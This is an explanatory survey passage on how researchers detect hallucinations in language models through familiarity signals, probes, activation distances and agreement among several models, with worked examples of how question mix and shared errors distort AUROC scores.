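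Asking the model directly whether it was sure that it knew a subject was less informative, because it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown subjects. Steering shifted this preference only slightly.

### Refusal as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement network that approximates the model with 30 million features, which resemble latents, and traced how these features raise or lower one another's activation while producing an answer.

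The model had no information about anyone named Michael Batkin. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it continued with "pickleball". When asked in a conversation which sport he plays, it apologized and replied that it could find no record of him.

The tracing suggests that the model declines by default. Features that are active in almost any conversation activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote an apology. Features for unfamiliar names activate that group further. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, instead activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, so the features that promote the name of a sport determine the reply.

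Changing the features in the original model mostly supported this account. Turning on the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the same features for Jordan sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical".

The mechanism can also produce wrong answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model apparently recognized Karpathy's name but could not recall any of his papers.

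Without any intervention, the model declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study. Batson has published papers too, so a refusal does not show that the training data lacked the answer.

These findings come from a few prompts and one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to change features by large amounts compared with normal activity, and turning on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

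### Distance from typical activations

Another kind of detector measures how unusual the whole hidden state is, without looking for a particular latent. A common choice in out-of-distribution detection is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(*h*) = √[(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)]

Here *μ* is the average hidden state in a reference set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the states vary in each direction and how those variations are related. The formula subtracts the average from the new state, rescales the difference by the usual spread in each direction, and takes the length of the result.

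Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A state 10 units from the average in the first number has a distance of 1, because differences of that size are normal there, while the same difference in the second number gives a distance of 10.

The meaning of the distance depends on the reference set. The question about Halvorsen may look quite typical compared with general text, but the hidden state at the end of her name might stand out when compared only with those for names that the model recalls facts about.

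The training data would be the ideal reference for measuring exposure, but using it would take a great deal of computation, even with access to it. Liu and colleagues adapted tools from out-of-distribution detection to language models and showed how much a poor substitute for the training data affects the results. One of their scores compares a hidden state, measured relative to the average state, with the direction that the model's output layer associates with the chosen token.

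When the reference point was an average over a small set of common-sense questions, the score detected wrong answers to similar questions with an AUROC of 0.628, slightly below perplexity at 0.632. The AUROC rose to 0.661 when the reference point was derived from the model's output layer, a method that needs no sample and gives a reference point of zero for this model.

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler distance in Gemma 2 9B. It measures the squared distance of a sparse autoencoder's latents from their average for factual answers, without adjusting for their usual spread. The gap in this distance between hallucinated and factual answers was negligible in the early layers and largest in the late ones.

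This differs from the separation between known and unknown names, which peaked around layer 9 in the smaller Gemma model. Both patterns could arise if a model processes the name first and an error develops later, but the studies used different models and measured different things. The reference average in *HalluSAE* also comes from answers labelled as factual, so a large distance indicates a departure from correct answers, not that the subject was absent from the training data.

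### Probes that predict a correct answer

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. To predict whether an answer will be right, researchers collect hidden states from many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and usually fit a formula such as

probability of a right answer = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b*.

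Some probes need only the subject's name. Ferrando and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gottesman and Geva in which the output of such probes correlated with the model's accuracy on questions about the subject. Other probes use a later point in the prompt, after the question ends but before the answer begins.

Ferrando and colleagues found that a single latent at that later point predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732 in the chat version of the first Gemma 2B model. In ordinary text, the same latent is active on statements about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation. The researchers counted only questions the model answered, and they had to leave out basketball players because it declined nearly all the questions about them.

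A probe's good score does not mean that the model holds the right answer but fails to give it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers to which two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, assigned the highest probability. On a set of true and false claims, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. On science questions, the figures were 84.1% and 88.6%.

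Much of the advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. The probe was rarely confidently right while the model was confidently wrong, except on the true and false claims. The probe had also learned from labelled examples that the model had not seen. After similar training, GPT-2 XL's own answers beat the probe on two of the three question sets. The researchers also note that a probe can find information the model does not use.

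In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared many detectors, including their own, which measures how hidden states spread out across layers. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.2 3B for four of the other detectors. The distance method, SATMD + MSP, combines Mahalanobis distances at each token with the probability of the answer. The probe, SAPLMA, is a classifier trained on hidden states.

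| Question set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Distance method | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Medical exams | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The probe beat perplexity most clearly in science and mathematics. On trivia, where errors are more likely to come from a missing fact, it did no better than perplexity with this model, but with Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.84 to perplexity's 0.78. All four methods were close to chance on MMLU.

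### Transfer to new question sets

Srey et al. and Liu et al., in their work on out-of-distribution detection, both say that trained classifiers transfer poorly to new kinds of questions. One likely reason is that a probe can learn which types of question a model tends to get right.

Suppose half of the questions ask for a country and the model gets 80% of them right, while the other half ask for a birthday and it gets 10% right. A probe that detects only the type of question, and nothing about the person, would have an AUROC of about 0.85. On a new set of only birthday questions, its AUROC would be 0.5.

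A fair test would therefore evaluate the probe separately on each type of question, or compare it with a classifier given only the question type. Testing the probe on questions about new people is not enough if the types of question stay the same.

Evidence is mixed on whether these methods transfer to new datasets. Chen and colleagues report that *HalluSAE*, which ends with a probe on 100 selected latents, outperformed existing methods on HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and factual answers, and on TriviaQA, their out-of-distribution test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's controlled comparison also favoured classifiers trained on hidden states. But a high score on one new dataset could reflect topics or answer formats similar to those in the training data, and a threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another even when the method still ranks answers well. InnerExpert's flags, for instance,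 were much less reliable outside the news questions.

### Two sources of information for a probe

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated where a probe's information comes from. They studied 12 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions. Their probes use hidden states from the model's answer, so they evaluate an answer already given instead of predicting one.

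For the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the researchers identified "South Carolina" and "capital" as the essential words. They then blocked attention from all later tokens to these words, in every layer up to the one the probe used. They called the case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction about the answer, and answer-anchored if it did not.

Blocking the essential words greatly changed the probe's output in some cases, called question-anchored, and barely affected it in others, called answer-anchored. Blocking random words from the question had little effect. When the model was given only its own answer, without the question, the probe's output again changed greatly in question-anchored cases but stayed nearly the same in answer-anchored ones. In answer-anchored cases, then, the probe must use information in the answer itself.

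Models answered question-anchored cases more accurately than answer-anchored ones, and on PopQA the question-anchored cases tended to involve more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the probe relies on the connection between question and answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns within the answer when the model lacks that knowledge.

The link between the champion's name and her birthplace could help the probe classify the answer. There is no such link for Halvorsen, so the probe would have to rely on the answer itself. This could work because invented answers may tend to differ from recalled ones in style or detail.

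The way the two groups are defined may explain part of this relationship. If blocking the question made the probe more likely to classify any answer as wrong, only answers it had first classified as right could change classification. Those answers would tend to be more accurate and to concern more popular subjects. Comparing the two groups only among answers first classified as right would test this explanation.

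A second classifier, given the original hidden states, identified which group a case belonged to, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93 on three models. Luo and colleagues used this to improve detection by adjusting how much the answer attends to the question. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Question set | Lowest token score in the answer | Ordinary probe | Probe with adjusted attention |
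|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Natural Questions | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The first column uses the model's raw output score for its least likely answer token, before conversion to a probability. On PopQA, this score did nearly as well as the ordinary probe. Some of PopQA's relations are also much easier to guess than others, so the probe's strong result there may come partly from recognizing the type of question.

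### Exposure, recall or a common name?

When the training data mentions a subject often, the model is usually familiar with its name and usually recalls more facts about it. On ordinary test questions, a signal that tracks mention count, name familiarity or factual recall will therefore seem to track the other two as well.

The labels in these experiments mostly come from the model's answers, so the signals track whether the model recalls a fact more closely than whether it saw the fact in training. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, also conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. If a model saw a fact in training but fails to recall it, a signal that tracks recall would wrongly suggest that the fact was missing from the training data.

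Experiments with invented people could separate the possibilities, because the researchers would control every mention.

| Keep the same | Change | A change in the signal would suggest that it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| How often the texts state each birthplace | One fixed wording or many | Recall, not just exposure |
| How often each name appears | Whether the texts give a birthplace | More than the frequency of the name |
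| The name in the question | Which of two people with that name it refers to | The person, not just the name |

The first comparison should produce a large difference in recall, as it did with the invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models*. If a signal stayed the same despite that difference, it would be a promising measure of exposure.

Researchers can run a similar test using the names of real people and a model whose training data is public. They could first compare people mentioned equally often in that data, some of whom the model recalls and some of whom it does not. They could then compare people whom the model recalls equally well but who are mentioned different numbers of times.

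A signal at the name is also limited because later words cannot affect earlier hidden states. "Marit Halvorsen was born in" and "Marit Halvorsen competed in" therefore produce identical states at the last token of her name. If the training data included a results table with her event but not her birthplace, the signal would be the same for both prompts, even though the model could correctly complete only the second. To distinguish them, a detector has to use a token after the words that specify the fact. The hidden state there also reflects the type of question, so a probe can respond to that instead of to familiarity with the subject.

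## Familiar subjects and wrong answers

Thousands of pages give a tennis champion's birthplace, but perhaps none names her first coach. A familiarity signal measured at her name is the same for both facts, so a model that relies on it may give a wrong name for the coach. Claude 3.5 Haiku made this kind of mistake when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy. A study of Polish models measured both familiarity and accuracy on the same set of names.

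### Recognizing athletes and getting them wrong

Bielik is a family of language models built for Polish. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four of them, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones like "Roman Lewandowicz". Each prompt was a single question in Polish, such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence."

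The study measures how widely activity spreads across the units, or neurons, of a layer's feed-forward network. It takes the measurement at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. If *aᵢ* is the activation of neuron *i*, that neuron's share of the activity is

*pᵢ* = *aᵢ*² / Σ *aⱼ*²

Two numbers summarize the shares:

IPR = Σ *pᵢ*²

S = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

IPR stands for inverse participation ratio, a quantity physicists use to describe whether a wave in a disordered material stays in one place or spreads out. S is the entropy of the shares. Four neurons with equal activations have an IPR of 0.25 and an entropy of 2 bits. If one activation is three times as large as the others, the IPR rises to 0.58 and the entropy falls to 1.2 bits. The idea behind the test is that recalling something about a known subject should activate a few neurons strongly, while inventing an answer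 should spread the activity across more of them.

The table gives the results for athletes. The dispersion column shows the better of the two measures at the best layer.

| Parameters | Dispersion, famous or invented (AUROC) | Probe, famous or invented (AUROC) | Famous athletes fully correct, strict | Famous athletes fully correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
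| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Picking the best of dozens of layers inflates a score, so Brzezinka repeated the selection 10,000 times with the labels shuffled. Only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded about 0.70 to 0.72. When Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half, dispersion still scored 0.93 to 0.97. However, the study reports the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so the scores show that the groups differ, but not that famous names had the more concentrated activity in every model.

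Invented names could also stand out because they are odd strings of letters. But dispersion separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00, so oddness can't be the main explanation. Oddness probably contributes something, because dispersion also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with scores of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models should know almost nothing about either group. In the other three domains, dispersion separated famous names from invented ones with scores of 0.95 to 1.00.

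Brzezinka measured accuracy by collecting five answers about each athlete and having Claude Opus 4.8 judge those about the famous ones. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed. Small models often identified the person correctly but added an invented honour, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict judge also failed some answers because they broke off at the 64-token limit or its verdict was unreadable. The lenient judge accepted harmless omissions and cut-off answers but still penalized significant invented achievements. Accuracy rose steeply with model size under both rules, while the familiarity signal was already close to its maximum in the smallest model.

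The models almost never declined to answer. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, an automated check found two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedged reply. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma 4 12B, given the same prompts, refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. A model can therefore have a strong familiarity signal without having learned to decline questions about unfamiliar subjects.

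### Errors within the famous group

To measure reliability, dispersion would also have to separate famous athletes whom a model describes correctly from those about whom it makes things up. The results on this test were weak and inconsistent. For the largest model under the lenient rule with all five answers correct, dispersion scored 0.681, slightly below the 0.701 from the entropy of the first answer token. A probe scored 0.929 on the same split, but the error group had only nine athletes. On the most balanced split, from the smallest model, the probe scored 0.584, less than the 0.677 it scored on one random shuffle of the labels. The study covered 42 athletes, too few to establish or rule out a signal of correctness.

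Brzezinka reports that semantic entropy did better at predicting correctness, with an AUROC of 0.872 for the largest model. That score covers all 126 athletes, though, and 84 of them are obscure or invented. If all 84 count as errors, as the study's labels imply, the largest model has 107 errors and 19 correct cases. A perfect familiarity detector would rank the 84 above every correct case and leave the other 23 errors tied with the correct ones. Its AUROC would be

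84/107 × 1 + 23/107 × 0.5 = 0.89

This is higher than semantic entropy's score, even though the detector would have no information about which famous athletes the model gets wrong. The same calculation gives 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model, where semantic entropy scored 0.829, and 0.84 for the 4.5-billion-parameter model, where it scored 0.776. The comparison with dispersion is also uneven, because the correctness test for dispersion used only the 42 famous athletes.

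The study has one author, and it measures accuracy only for athletes. Claude models judged the answers, grouped them by meaning and counted the refusals, so a shared gap in their knowledge of Polish sport would affect all three tasks. The study also compares famous people with invented ones, which is an easy contrast, and includes nobody of middling fame. It infers exposure in training from fame, without checking any training data.

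The control tests on Gemma 4 suggest that the signal depends on the model's familiarity with a person and not on that person's fame in Poland. Across the four domains, dispersion averaged 0.83 in a smaller Gemma 4 model and 0.91 in the 12-billion-parameter one. The signal was weakest for athletes and musicians, many of whom are well known mainly in Poland.

### Wrong answers from the usual recall process

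Errors about familiar subjects can be hard to detect because the model produces them in much the same way as correct answers. Cheang and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 12,293 questions, each asking for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of a person in Wikidata.

They divided the wrong answers by how much the model relied on its internal representation of the person. In their example prompt, "Barack Obama was born in the city of", "Chicago" would be an associated hallucination, because the model has connected that city with him in other contexts, while "Tokyo" would be an unassociated one, with no real link to the name. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

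The researchers then disturbed the computation, for example by blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the person's name. This greatly changed the model's predictions for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but had less effect on unassociated hallucinations. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between hidden states within each group was about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated hallucinations, and about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. Without much information about the person, the model's state depended more on the wording of the question, which many prompts shared.

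The two kinds of error also occurred with different people. Among the least viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. Among the most viewed, 14% were associated hallucinations. A model that has learned more about a person has more correct facts to recall, but also more names and dates that it can wrongly connect with the question.

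The next table shows how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
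| Consistency of five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Part of this gap arises because the researchers sorted the errors into two groups by reliance on the subject, and some of the detectors measure something close to that. But page views, which come from outside the model, show the same gap. Page views also did nearly as well as the probes on unassociated hallucinations, so looking up each person's popularity could have detected much of what the probes did.

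Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. After Cheang and colleagues taught Llama to decline questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that led to associated hallucinations, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it instead on questions that had produced associated hallucinations raised its refusal rate on new questions of that kind to only 33%.

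The paper's original title overstates these results. A score of 0.69 is weak but better than chance, and some of it could come from the probe learning which of the four relations the model tends to get wrong. The experiments cover two small models and short factual completions, so they don't show how larger models behave, particularly those that write out their reasoning first.

Wrong answers also have different causes. According to The Stack, a technology news site, researchers at Google and the Technion distinguish errors due to missing knowledge from wrong answers that a model gives even though it encodes the right one. More training data about the fact would fill the gap only in the first case.

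A model can answer correctly about a familiar subject in one language and wrongly in another. In an informal experiment, Gemma 2 2B completed an English sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location with "Paris", at a probability of 47%. In Arabic, its most likely answer was Dubai, at 32%. For an invented tower in Arabic, its top prediction reached only 9%, so the model responded differently to the familiar name. One possible reason for the error is that the Arabic word for tower, *burj*, is part of the name of Dubai's Burj Khalifa. The experimenter also transferred internal features from the Eiffel Tower prompt to the invented tower prompt and boosted them, which raised the probability of Dubai from 2.8% to 7.5%. The experiment used only three pairs of Arabic prompts, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

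### A perfect detector of the wrong thing

A detector of unfamiliar subjects can look like a good detector of errors. Suppose a model answers 800 questions on familiar subjects and gets 10% of them wrong, then answers 200 on unfamiliar subjects and gets 80% of those wrong.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects | 80 | 720 |
| Unfamiliar subjects | 160 | 40 |

A perfect familiarity detector flags exactly the 200 unfamiliar questions. It catches 160 of the 240 errors (67%) and leaves 720 of the 760 right answers (95%) unflagged. Its AUROC is the average of these two rates, 0.81. But the detector gives all 800 familiar questions the same score, so it can't help find the 80 errors among them. On a test with only familiar questions, its AUROC would be 0.5.

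Changing only the mix of questions changes the score. The next table keeps the total number of questions at 1,000 and the error rates at 10% and 80%.

| Unfamiliar questions | Total errors | Errors caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 135 | 40 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 240 | 160 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 450 | 400 | 0.85 |

The mix of subjects can also make the ranking of detectors misleading. A second detector that ranked a random wrong answer above a random right one 70% of the time, whether or not the subjects were familiar, would have an AUROC of 0.70 on every mix in the table. On the original test it would score lower than the familiarity detector, 0.70 to 0.81, but it would be better for someone who mostly asks about famous people, because it is the only one of the two that helps with familiar subjects.

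Llama's errors were similarly imbalanced, with unassociated hallucinations making up 84% of them. A detector with AUROCs of 0.93 on those and 0.69 on associated hallucinations would score about 0.89 on all errors, and the overall score would not show its weakness on the subjects people ask about most.

### Reading a benchmark score

Familiarity is one of several differences between questions that can raise a detector's score. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, distinguish information about the model, such as whether it holds a fact, from information about the question, such as its subject area. A detector that relies on the subject area takes the same shortcut as a probe that only distinguishes country questions from birthday questions. This shortcut is very effective on one set of factual questions, where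 they found that Llama 3 8B's accuracy was close to 0 or 100% in many subject areas.

A detector can also use the format of a question as a shortcut. A guess on a two-choice question is right about half the time, while a guess on an open question is almost always wrong. Faulty answer keys add another shortcut. If the reference lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that correctly answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and the detector can learn that questions about people's fields tend to produce hallucinations.

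Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well a detector could do from the question alone and subtracting that from its full score. This assumes that information from the question and information from the model are separate, but they can overlap. For instance, a well-informed reader could infer the champion's fame from the question, and that fame is also why the model has learned so much about her. Subtraction may therefore remove part of a signal that does come from the model's knowledge. The method is still a useful check on whether someone needs access to the model's internal state.

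Hallucination rates can differ greatly between subject areas. *HalluScan* (2026) reports rates of 2.5% on common-sense questions and 93% on scientific ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, a detector that recognized only the subject area would have an AUROC of about 0.95. The paper's own consistency score was much less informative across its 600 responses. The hallucination rate was 36% in the eighth of responses with the most confident scores and 73% in the eighth with the least confident.

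The best way to measure a signal can depend on the subject of the questions. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several statistics of a model's internal states on errors of increasing severity. For the most severe errors, the best AUROC was 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. The best layers were 30 and 31 for mathematics, but 14 to 16 for history and counting. A detector tuned on mathematics could therefore use the wrong layers for history questions.

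Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue more generally in *Mycelium* that a detection score is specific to the benchmark used to measure it. Benchmarks differ in where the answers come from, which errors the labels cover, and whether the labels apply to words, claims or whole responses. A detector that scores 0.85 on one benchmark is therefore not necessarily better than a detector that scores 0.75 on another.

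To judge how well a method detects what a model has seen, the most informative figure is the AUROC within a narrow group of questions, such as the birthplaces of people mentioned about equally often in the training data. Cheang and colleagues likewise recommend reporting results separately for associated and unassociated hallucinations. A benchmark that gives only one overall score should at least state how many questions of each kind it contains and how often the model gets each kind wrong.

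### Right answers about unfamiliar subjects

The 40 right answers in the unfamiliar row are the opposite problem. A familiarity detector flags them all, so a system that refuses every flagged question would withhold them. Their number depends on how easily a model can infer the answers. If the 200 questions asked for a country of birth instead of a town, a model might get 70% right from the names alone. The detector would then flag 140 right answers and only 60 wrong ones, and its AUROC would fall from 0.81 to 0.63, even though it would still identify unfamiliar subjects perfectly.

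Researchers who want to measure stored knowledge try to exclude questions that a model can answer by guessing. Cheang and colleagues left out country of citizenship for this reason and chose relations whose answers are harder to guess. Even so, about 5% of Llama's answers about the people with the fewest page views were correct. Some of these may be lucky guesses, and others may be facts the model learned in training, since page views are only a rough measure of how much the model saw about a person.

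An inferred answer can also be useful if the model labels it as an inference. Inferring that Halvorsen was born in Norway is useful in this way, but inferring that her town was Bergen is not, so a system would also have to account for what the question asks for.

Familiarity is an even weaker guide to correctness when the prompt includes a source document. If a user pastes in Halvorsen's obituary, the model can copy her birthplace from it even if her name never appeared in training. This fits *MemoReason*, which found no clear effect of name frequency on such tasks. Seo and colleagues note that errors with a passage present may come from misreading or faulty inference. In these cases, checking the answer against the passage is more useful than measuring the name's familiarity.

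Brzezinka suggests using dispersion to decide which questions to send to a search system. Dispersion is better suited to this than to judging answers, because it measures familiarity with the subject. In the test of 1,000 questions, suppose searching reduces the error rate on the 200 unfamiliar questions from 80% to 15%, leaving 30 errors. Total errors then fall from 240 to 110, but 80 of those 110 are on familiar subjects, which this method doesn't send to search.

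## Agreement on the same wrong answer

Sending questions about unfamiliar subjects to a search system still left 80 wrong answers about familiar ones. Comparing answers from several models might catch some of these. But if the models all learned the name of the tennis champion's first coach from the same mistaken page, they will give the same wrong name, and the comparison will not reveal the error.

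### Three models, each right on 80% of questions

Suppose three models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ of the questions, or 51.2%, and all three are wrong on 0.2³, or 0.8%. They agree on 52% of the questions, and 98.5% of those unanimous answers are right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general formula for *K* independent models that are each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*:

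chance that a unanimous answer is right = 1 / (1 + (*q*/*p*)ᴷ)

If three models are each right on 80% of questions and always give the same answer, their agreement adds no information. In an intermediate case, the models give the same answer on a random half of the questions and answer independently on the rest. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 questions.

| Errors | All right | All wrong | Split | Unanimous answers that are right |
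|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 512 | 8 | 480 | 98.5% |
| Alike on a random half | 656 | 104 | 240 | 86.3% |
| Always alike | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80.0% |

In the middle row, 100 of the 104 shared errors come from the half of the questions on which the models answer alike. Adding models that also answer alike on that half would not remove these errors, and it would make a unanimous answer less reliable. Ten models would seldom all agree on the half they answer independently, so most unanimous answers would come from the half they answer alike, and only 82% of all unanimous answers would be right.

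A user who can't tell which answers are wrong can still see how often the models split. Three independent models should split on 48% of these questions, so a group that splits on only 24% may be sharing errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit" if it remains after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy. Easy questions also reduce splits. If the models were always right on half the questions and independently right 60% of the time on the rest, they would split on only 36% of all questions, yet 95% of their unanimous answers would be right.

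*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a real case much like this example. GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model were each right about 82% of the time when deciding how prediction-market questions had turned out. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.93% of the time. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Llama model was also wrong 77% of the time.

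The usual summary of such overlap is the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. It is 0.5 in the middle row of the table. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) converts the average correlation *ρ* among *N* answers into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Three models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent models, and at that correlation no number of models can count as more than two. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

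### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option. Leaving out right answers prevents two accurate models from looking similar just because both are usually right.

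When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on average 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on Helm. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

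The comparison with random choice may overstate how much models have in common. Test writers usually try to make wrong options plausible, so most models may pick the same one even if they learned from different texts. But a shared error misleads anyone relying on agreement, whatever its cause.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that also uses the probability a model gives to each option. It compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected if their errors were independent:

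CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option if each samples an option from its own probabilities. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both choose the same wrong option on 0.04/3, or about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

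Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models on two difficult multiple-choice tests. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, since errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

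Newer studies have also found that models from different companies share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers. On one test set, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an openly available one that judged answers in the same way. Choosing another company's best model may therefore add little independence, while a weaker model may add more but also make more mistakes.

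Shared errors also occur in specialized subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

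The correlation between pairs of models also doesn't determine how often a whole group is wrong together. If three models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, all three could be wrong on anywhere from 4% to 12% of the questions. They would agree on 76% of the questions regardless, but their unanimous answers would be right about 95% of the time at the 4% end of that range and 84% of the time at the 12% end.

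Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures how often 67 models from 21 providers fail together. On 330 competition mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.3%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On some of the 17 problems, the models gave different wrong answers, so comparing their answers would have revealed a disagreement. The count could also include errors in the answer key.

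Some measures of shared error reflect things other than shared beliefs. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied which multiple-choice questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern followed the options' letters rather than their content, and it depended on a single small model. Changing the order of the options can expose this kind of agreement.

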